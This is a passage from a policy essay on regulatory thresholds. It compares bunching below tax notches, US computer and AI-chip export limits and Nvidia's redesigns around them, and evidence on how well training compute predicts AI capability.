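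The Japanese rules measured fuel economy directly, but their strictness depended on a car's weight. A second proxy can therefore distort a rule even when the main measurement is good. California's AI law similarly uses revenue to determine which frontier developers have the heavier duties, although revenue is harder to adjust than a car's weight.

### Firms that cross the line by choice

British businesses must register for VAT once their turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. The notch can be very large. A hairdresser with takings of £81,000 who registered at the 20 percent rate without raising prices would owe a sixth of those takings, or £13,500, less the VAT on supplies. If those supplies cost £6,000 including VAT, the hairdresser could reclaim £1,000, so crossing the threshold would cost £12,500 a year.

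Liu, Lockwood and colleagues linked VAT and corporation tax records from 2004 to 2014 in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They found that firms bunched below the VAT registration threshold, but that almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily.

Registering for VAT suits some businesses, and staying below the threshold suits others. A joiner who fits out offices can add VAT to the bill, and VAT-registered customers can reclaim it. Registration then adds little but paperwork, and it lets the joiner reclaim VAT on timber and tools. A hairdresser's customers can't reclaim VAT, and the hairdresser has little to reclaim because the main input is labour, which carries no VAT. Consistent with this, firms that sold more to consumers and bought fewer inputs were more likely to bunch just below the threshold.

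The effect of competition on bunching is less clear. The published paper's theory predicts more bunching in competitive markets, but an earlier version, *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), reported some evidence of less.

The earlier version also found suggestive evidence that firms stayed below the line by under-reporting sales. A hairdresser who closes on Fridays and one who leaves some cash sales out of the books can report the same turnover. *VAT notches* (Liu and Lockwood 2015), a still earlier version, estimated that the elasticity of the VAT base was between 0.09 and 0.18. On the usual reading, reported turnover falls by 0.09 to 0.18 percent when firms keep 1 percent less of each extra pound of sales. A response this modest can still produce visible bunching when the notch is large.

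### How large the losses are

The studies measure losses in such different ways that nobody can rank them on one scale.

| Study | Response to the line | Real or reported | Estimated loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and colleagues, Pakistan | Reported margins cluster where the two taxes are equal | Almost all reported | Revenue gain of 74% in a simulation, without supply-chain effects |
| Shah, Pakistan | About half of importers declare the presumed markup | Reported | Lost VAT; heavy burden on loss-making firms |
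| Garicano and colleagues, France | Spike at 49 employees | Assumed to be mainly real | 1.3% to 3.4% of GDP |
| Askenazy and colleagues, France | Spike absent from payroll records | Mostly reported | Probably smaller than earlier estimates |
| Liu and colleagues, Britain | Bunching below the VAT line, with many voluntary registrations | Probably both | Not compared here |
| Oates and Schwab, England | Clusters at 9, 14 and 19 windows | Mostly real | 13.4% of revenue |
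| Sallee and Slemrod, United States | Cars just on the favourable side of tax steps | Real but small | Spending on trivial fuel savings |
| Ito and Sallee, Japan | About 10% of vehicles made heavier | Real | About $1 billion a year in safety costs |

An average can obscure large losses for people near a tax threshold. In Oates and Schwab's simulation of 1,000 households, the excess burden of the window tax was 13.4 percent of the revenue. Among households that chose 9 or 14 windows, it was 62 percent of the tax they paid. Those with nine windows paid no tax, so their entire loss came from having fewer windows than they wanted.

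The simulation values windows by what the occupants would pay for them, so it leaves out harm to the neighbours. In 1781 a doctor in Carlisle traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a crowded house whose occupants had blocked up every window they could spare. One of the paper's reviewers advised treating the doctor's opinion with caution, but medical officers petitioned Parliament in 1846 to abolish the tax on health grounds.

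Misreporting to avoid a tax or threshold usually wastes fewer resources than changing real behavior. A French employer who leaves one worker off a form can still employ that worker, whereas a family that bricks up a window loses the light. For a safety regulator, however, misreporting can be worse, because a real change may reduce the danger while a false report only hides it.

### What predicts strong bunching

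The studies point to several conditions that make people more likely to bunch, including a large gain from reaching the favourable side of a threshold. In Pakistan, the excess was 4.47 bins for firms that faced a 35 percent profit tax rate and 2.00 bins for those that faced a 20 percent rate. Inventing costs saves a firm more when the profit tax rate is higher, so its reports change more when that saving disappears.

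Responses also depend on how easily people can adjust. A manufacturer can fine-tune a car before production, and an employer can change its reported headcount on paper. When William Pitt tripled the window tax in 1797, people blocked up thousands of windows the next day. The Pakistani corporations seem to have been slower. After the threshold moved in 2010, the excess was less than half of what it had been in earlier years, perhaps because some firms needed time to respond. Another possible explanation is that the new threshold affected firms with higher profit margins, which may have evaded less to begin with.

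When adjusting is hard, few people bunch, but those who do give up a lot. Oates and Schwab estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of windows would have reduced demand by only about 1.5 percent. People valued their windows highly, so a household that went without several to reach a notch lost much more than one that cared little about windows. Similarly, an AI developer that badly needs more compute will probably cross a threshold and accept the duties. The absence of a cluster would then be poor evidence of how much the developers that did stop short had lost.

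Whether the response is real or only reported depends largely on who measures the proxy. Inspectors counted windows from the street and the law punished temporary bricking, so people altered their houses. French employers reported their own headcount without any checks, and they responded by changing the number they reported. Independent measurement doesn't stop people from responding to a threshold, but it makes them more likely to change what is being measured. Whether this is an improvement depends on what they change. For example, Japanese regulators could weigh every car accurately, and manufacturers responded by making the cars heavier.

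Firms have less reason to bunch below a threshold when crossing it benefits them, as it does the British joiner. An AI developer might similarly accept the duties if its customers wanted the safety tests anyway. But a developer whose customers cared only about price would, like the hairdresser, have more reason to stay below the threshold.

### Applying this to a few dozen models

Bunching estimates need a lot of data, and AI regulators have very little. Suppose three models would normally fall in the range just below a compute threshold, and six appear there. If models fall into the range independently, six or more will appear by chance about 8 percent of the time, and eight or more around 1 percent of the time. For the same doubling in a large tax file, with 300 firms expected and 600 observed, chance would not be a serious explanation.

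Models are not independent either, because one company may train several versions of the same model and its competitors may use similar chips and budgets. Training runs can also cluster at particular sizes because of the number of chips in a data centre. With a few dozen models, an economist can't fit a reliable smooth curve through these clusters, and small changes to the curve could create or remove the apparent excess.

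The sizes of the responses to tax thresholds don't carry over to compute thresholds. A French firm that reports 49 employees instead of 50 understates its size by 2 percent, whereas the European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30 percent, so developers have more room to choose a convenient figure. Small shopkeepers may not notice a threshold, but a company spending $100 million on a training run can pay lawyers and engineers to study it first. These differences suggest that developers could respond more precisely than most taxpayers. But a developer racing its competitors may not want to give up any capability to avoid paperwork.

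The car studies are the closest comparison, because a limited number of companies design each product deliberately and know the rules in advance. Ito and Sallee also followed individual models through redesigns, a method that doesn't require a smooth curve. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's plans for a training run before a rule was announced with what it then trained. If the threshold later moved, the regulator could check whether new models followed it.

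Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu's method of comparing two records would work even for a single AI model. The second record could be the cloud provider's bill for chip-hours. French labour inspectors had thousands of firms near the threshold and didn't use the payroll data to look for false headcounts. With only thirty models to check, a regulator could ask for the bills for all of them.

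## Performance limits in computer export controls

The United States has required licences to export computers above a certain speed since long before there were laws about training compute. Officials couldn't see what a foreign buyer would calculate, so they used speed as a proxy for military usefulness.

### Theoretical operations per second

In the 1990s the measure was composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters worked it out from a computer's design, without running anything on it. For a single processor the score was:

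score = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the number of calculations per second, in millions, and WL is the word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handles. A 64-bit calculation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half. Exporters used whichever word length gave the highest score, then combined the scores of all the processors in the machine.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, traces the history of these limits. From 1996 the limits depended on the destination. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer, while Iran and Libya could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about "tier 3", a group of some 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

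| Date announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Applied to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers | Few existed, nearly all American |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers | Newer machines and wider uses |
| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 | Study of what foreign buyers could get |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 | Rapid technical change |
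| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 | Rapid technical change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | 26,000-MTOPS machines expected within months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 | President saw no meaningful standard to apply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 | 32-processor servers expected |

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold between the start of 1996 and the start of 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold over the same period.

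The government usually raised the limit because faster computers had become common or soon would. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), officials called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" because machines that fast were widely available. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that officials had set this limit slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of the eight-processor machines that manufacturers expected to sell early the next year.

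That is a judgment about what the government could control and has little to do with what a weapons designer needs. The law required the President to report on all the military uses of computers up to the new limit, but the report covered only 22 of the 172 uses the auditors knew of. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. By 2002 anyone in China could buy a machine almost 200 times as fast without a licence, though fighters were no less dangerous than before.

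The justifications were shaky even as market forecasts. The 190,000 limit was based on the expectation that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would soon be common. When GAO checked later in 2002, only one of ten companies had such a machine, IT World Canada reported, and GAO called the decision to raise the limit "analytically weak".

### How clusters defeated the measure

The limit applied to individual computers, but buyers could link several together. GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, from readily available parts. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them would reach 70,000 before losses. One Indian computing centre that advertised its clusters was already on the American list of buyers who might divert equipment to weapons programmes.

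Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff must schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. But GAO judged the whole control system ineffective, and found that none of the three replacement measures under study would have solved the problem, because each was still based on the performance of a single machine.

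The government kept MTOPS for another five years. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. The law was also an obstacle to change, because a 1998 defence act had written composite theoretical performance into statute. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but kept them because the act required it.

In 2006 the United States adopted a new formula, agreed with 39 other countries, called adjusted peak performance:

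APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the peak speed of the machine's vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once, and S is the peak speed of its other processors. Both are measured in trillions of operations per second, counting only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The limit was 0.75, so a machine with only vector processors needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine with no vector processors needed one above 2.5 trillion.

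The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave its reasons for replacing MTOPS in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Cheap processors had acquired fast circuits for the short numbers used in sound and video, so the old formula overstated their scientific usefulness by as much as a factor of two. The overstatement is exactly twofold for a chip that does 16-bit calculations four times as fast as 64-bit ones. MTOPS also treated racks of cheap processors like the specialised vector machines that mattered more for defence work.

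The new measure did not stop clusters either. The bureau set the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's fastest computers, and it concentrated on proprietary machines it could still control. This was arguably sensible, but it meant giving up control of much of what the rule had once covered.

### Limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the bureau began to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Under one main test, described in Norton Rose Fulbright's *New export controls on semiconductor and advanced computing related items to China*, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800.

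Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both criteria for control. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A company spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

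Nvidia used the same method to greater effect with the H800, a version of the newer H100. The H800's processing score of 15,832 was more than three times the limit, but its data link ran at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

The bureau rewrote the test in October 2023. Its own summary, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that it dropped the data link and kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it communicated. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, the bureau added a second measure:

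performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. If Nvidia had cut it in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496 and the same density, so it would still have needed a licence. Quarters, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not have needed one, but linking four times as many chips is more expensive and reduces speed.

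The bureau also required exporters to notify it before selling chips in a band just below these limits. The band started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was reported within weeks. Its published speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its silicon area is 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, which gives a density of 2.9, also below the limit. The new limits also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* lists with the A800 and H800. Nvidia soon sold a version of the card for China with a TPP of 4,708.

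The H20 was much weaker than the H800 at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a great deal when running a trained model, but the 2023 limits didn't count it, much as the British horsepower formula ignored the length of the piston stroke.

| Chip | Processing score | Data link (GB/s) | Relevant limit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 4,800 and 600 (2022) | Met both parts |
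| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 4,800 and 600 (2022) | Missed one part |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 4,800 and 600 (2022) | Missed one part |
| H20 | 2,368 | No longer counted | 2,400 (2023) | 1.3% below |
| H200 | 15,832 | No longer counted | 21,000 for case-by-case review (2026) | 25% below |
| MI325X | 20,800 | No longer counted | 21,000 for case-by-case review (2026) | 1% below |

### The rules in late 2026

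The government blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, although the chip was under every published limit, and lifted the block that summer. In December, President Trump announced that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20.

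Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials consider each application to export a chip to China on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They previously presumed they would refuse a licence, and still do for chips at or above either limit. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch.

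The MI325X is within 1 percent of the limit, but AMD didn't design it to be, because the chip was on sale before the limit existed. Officials named it in the rule as an example of what they meant to include. The 28,000-MTOPS limit was likewise set just above the performance of a machine that manufacturers had already planned. Anyone looking for bunching among chips near a limit would need to know whether the chip or the limit came first.

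Under case-by-case review, the TPP figure is a first filter, and the result depends on the reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Until recently a Chinese company could lawfully avoid the chip limits by renting restricted chips in another country and training its models on them remotely. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

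A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some buyers headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

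Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 758 H100s. The bureau has at last written a limit that takes clusters into account, by adding up chips and even sites. But a customer can still spread its work over separate data centres, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

### Smuggling

Evasion, such as smuggling, is much harder to measure than avoidance, such as renting, but courts have established a few cases. In the 1990s Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded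 guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and elsewhere.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The Texas case would account for perhaps 5,000, at $30,000 each. Prosecutors find only part of any illegal trade, so the estimate could still be right, but nobody has confirmed it in court or by inspection.

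Other cases are still allegations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on the Megaspeed investigation, which concerns the alleged diversion of chips through Singapore, and on whether officials mishandled it.

Inspections of exported computers have never kept up with the number exported. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on computers that were by then too slow to need a licence.

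### Did the controls cost their targets anything?

Defenders of the controls can point to the H20. The first version of the limit slowed the links between chips, but until October 2023 a Chinese company could still buy a chip with the full processing speed of an H100. Under the second version, the H20 had 15 percent of that speed, so matching the processing speed of one H100 took nearly seven H20s, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

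The slower links also made training harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote special software to manage the traffic between chips and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Some of this would have been necessary on H100s too. DeepSeek still produced a model close to the best of its time on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the rule. Critics of the controls cite this result just as often.

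The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then, although some of the delayed business may return once the licences are settled. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a company that installs AI hardware, makes the broadest claim, that data suggest the controls widened the US-China gap in computing power. This is plausible, but the United States was also spending heavily on data centres and would have pulled ahead to some extent without the controls.

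The existence of smuggling is itself some evidence that the limits hurt, since nobody pays a smuggler for something they can buy openly.

### From chips to training runs

A chip limit applies to speed, whereas a compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training. With 758 H100s running at half their peak speed, a developer would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 309 days and California's 10²⁶ in about eight and a half years. Linking small machines, which got around the MTOPS limits, doesn't avoid a compute threshold as long as the developer counts the operations on all of them.

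Chipmakers also have more at stake than AI developers. A chip just over the limit could lose the whole Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and orders after the block in 2025. A developer just over 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish some documents and report incidents. Nvidia's speed in redesigning chips is therefore probably near the upper end of what to expect from AI developers. With the A800 and H20, Nvidia also changed the hardware itself, because customers and laboratories can test a chip. Developers estimate their own training compute, so they could change the estimate without changing how they train.

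A fixed computing limit goes out of date quickly. The government raised its MTOPS limits seven times in eight years, and it has rewritten the main test for AI chips or added to it three times since 2022. Each time, part of the cause was that ordinary products were reaching the limit. Compute thresholds face the same pressure as more developers become able to afford a given amount of training.

Legal procedure made the problem worse. Under the 1998 act, exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to tier 3 countries, and the President could raise that speed only after giving Congress six months' notice. The level rose to 6,500 MTOPS in February 2000, and the White House announced an increase to 12,500 the same day. That increase took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the President proposed 28,000 to Congress. California, New York and Illinois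 have no such waiting period, but each needs a new law to change its threshold.

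## How well training compute predicts capability and risk

A compute threshold works only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and if more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Researchers have measured the link between compute and capability on hundreds of models, but they have hardly measured the link between capability and danger, partly because the disasters lawmakers worry about haven't happened.

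### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the evidence for the first link comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token in a text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a widely used form:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for compute. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can fully predict text. The other two terms are power laws, so each doubling of N or D shrinks its term by a fixed proportion. Researchers train many models and choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the recorded losses.

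In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.82. A model with a tenth of the compute, with parameters and tokens reduced by the same factor, has a predicted loss of 1.87. Ten times the compute therefore raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 15.3 to 16.2 percent. Other researchers who refitted the data got somewhat different values, but the smooth decline in loss as compute grows is well established.

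### From loss to skills

A small, smooth improvement in loss can produce a large jump in what a model can do. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, it does so 82 percent of the time.

Forecasters therefore often work in two stages. They predict the loss from a scaling law, then convert it into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

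score = d + a ÷ (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

Here d is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can add to it, b is the steepness of the curve, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between d and d + a. If every existing model is on the flat bottom of the curve, their scores are of little use for estimating L₀. This is usually the case for a dangerous skill that no model has yet, so the forecasts that regulators most want are also the least reliable.

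Scores on some skills can level off while the loss keeps falling, and on a few tests larger models do worse than smaller ones. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, reviewed this evidence in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She reported that code generation had improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills had been much more erratic, and many published scaling laws were based on fewer than 100 models.

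### Comparing released models

Scaling laws usually describe models that one team trained in one way, but a regulator has to compare models from companies that use different data and methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), the largest study of such differences, relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

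Compute, developer and release period together explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, and compute by itself accounted for 32 percent. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounted for 45 percent. Across the whole sample, ten times more compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, after correcting for guesses. Among the larger models from major developers, the same increase would raise it only to about 61 percent.

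Individual models vary widely around these averages. Mertens and colleagues compared how efficiently the major developers' models turned compute into test scores, after allowing for who made them and when. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics test. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then for two models from the same developer and period, the one with more compute has the following chances of being better.

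| Difference in training compute | Larger run scores higher on MMLU-Pro | Larger run scores higher in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 70% | 65% |
| 10 times | 87% | 79% |
| 100 times | 99% | 94% |

Training compute can therefore separate a leading model from a student project, but it is a poor guide to which of two models just above and just below a threshold is more capable. The overall correlation between compute and capability mostly reflects comparisons between models with very different amounts of compute, because models near the top of the sample's range used over 1,000 times as much as those near the bottom.

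Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This figure is uncertain because it comes from breaking down the scores of individual top models, chiefly GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. The study uses an outside estimate equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4's compute is usually estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5's pre-training would have used about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of the study's estimate.

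With the lower figure and the same slope, extra compute would account for about three quarters of the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the sample, to GPT-4.5. With the higher figure, it accounts for more than the entire improvement, so the study has to treat GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient. Compute remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 models whose estimates came from this source, so the general finding probably holds.

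The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many of the 809 models are modified versions of the same base models. The study assigns each modified version its base model's compute. It leaves out reasoning models, which now include all the leading models, because nobody had data on the compute they use to work through a problem at length before they answer.

### A single scale for capability

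One test can't represent everything a model does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, assuming that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. It uses no information about compute, so any relation between compute and capability in the results is not built in by the method.

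Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To measure the slope, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units, somewhat more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gain varied between families, from about 0.28 units in one to 0.46 in another, and each family contained only four models.

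The research group Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A single number is a reasonable summary because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two tested different kinds of skill. Part of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

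The compute figures in such comparisons are often rough estimates. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. In one hardware-based analysis, it assumed that chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. The same number of chip-hours could therefore yield compute estimates that differ by a factor of 2.3 for pre-training and 4 for reinforcement learning. Such errors make the measured relation between compute and performance look weaker than it is, unless estimators have used a model's performance to guess its compute, which would make the relation look stronger.

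### What happens after pre-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then adjust it with methods such as reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Scaling laws mostly describe pre-training.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much, and the only model they knew of above 14 percent was a small robotics model. That proportion has since grown. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in capability to this kind of training.

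GPT-5 is the clearest example of the change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, because the company focused on improving the later stages of training. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09. At their average slope, a developer would need 28 times the compute to gain that much by scaling alone. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

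European law counts compute used for reinforcement learning before release, since the AI Act's preamble lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside pre-training. However, an operation in reinforcement learning may not add as much capability as one in pre-training, or the same kind, and Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. It would therefore be a mistake to predict capability from the combined total using a curve fitted to pre-training.

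Other improvements add little to measured training compute. Better training data can replace some compute, and a developer can let a finished model search the web, run programs or read whole books included in a prompt. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which may be above California's threshold.

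Specialised models can be powerful in one field with very little compute. Hooker gives the example of xTrimoPGLM, a protein model trained with about six times the revoked American order's biology threshold of 10²³ operations, but only 6 percent of the European threshold. She notes that it did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models, so a lower threshold for biology would have caught it without necessarily catching anything dangerous. Regulators can't use general language models to work out where the threshold for protein models should be.

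### Trading training for inference

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run for longer. The most common method, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), is to make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and much harder for an untested recipe.

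The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues that tested models on school competition mathematics. On problems the smaller model could sometimes solve, extra inference let it outperform a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total compute. If developers trained both on the same text, the larger model would take about 14 times as much training compute, a bigger difference than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

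The substitution has limits, because more pre-training worked better for the hardest problems in those experiments. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference is the better use of compute only if the task is easy enough and the method of picking answers is good. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. In the example above, making 50 attempts doesn't help if each has no chance of success.

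*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a simple proposed trade-off in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If that holds, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need 100 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁶. A company answering millions of questions a day could hardly afford that for every customer, but a criminal who needed a single answer might. *Beyond Training* therefore treats the lack of any rule on inference as a loophole.

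In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord calls inference a threat to the whole approach of training thresholds, although he notes that many techniques reach a plateau. He suggests a possible fix, which is to cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, that were trained to benefit from heavy inference. A model with only about 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the lower threshold. Since developers now routinely train models to reason, this rule would cover many ordinary models.

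*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used in a model's development and deployment, with cloud providers tracking heavy use. It says that this would be more intrusive, because providers would have to learn what their customers were doing, and that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts of compute.

Another problem with simply adding inference compute to training compute is that the total would mostly measure a model's popularity. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 110 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, uses about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A hundred attempts at a dangerous question would add less than a ten-millionth to the total. A popular service giving a billion such answers a day would double the total in under five days without the model becoming any more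 capable. Popularity does matter for some risks, but the training threshold isn't meant to detect it.

### Why capability isn't risk

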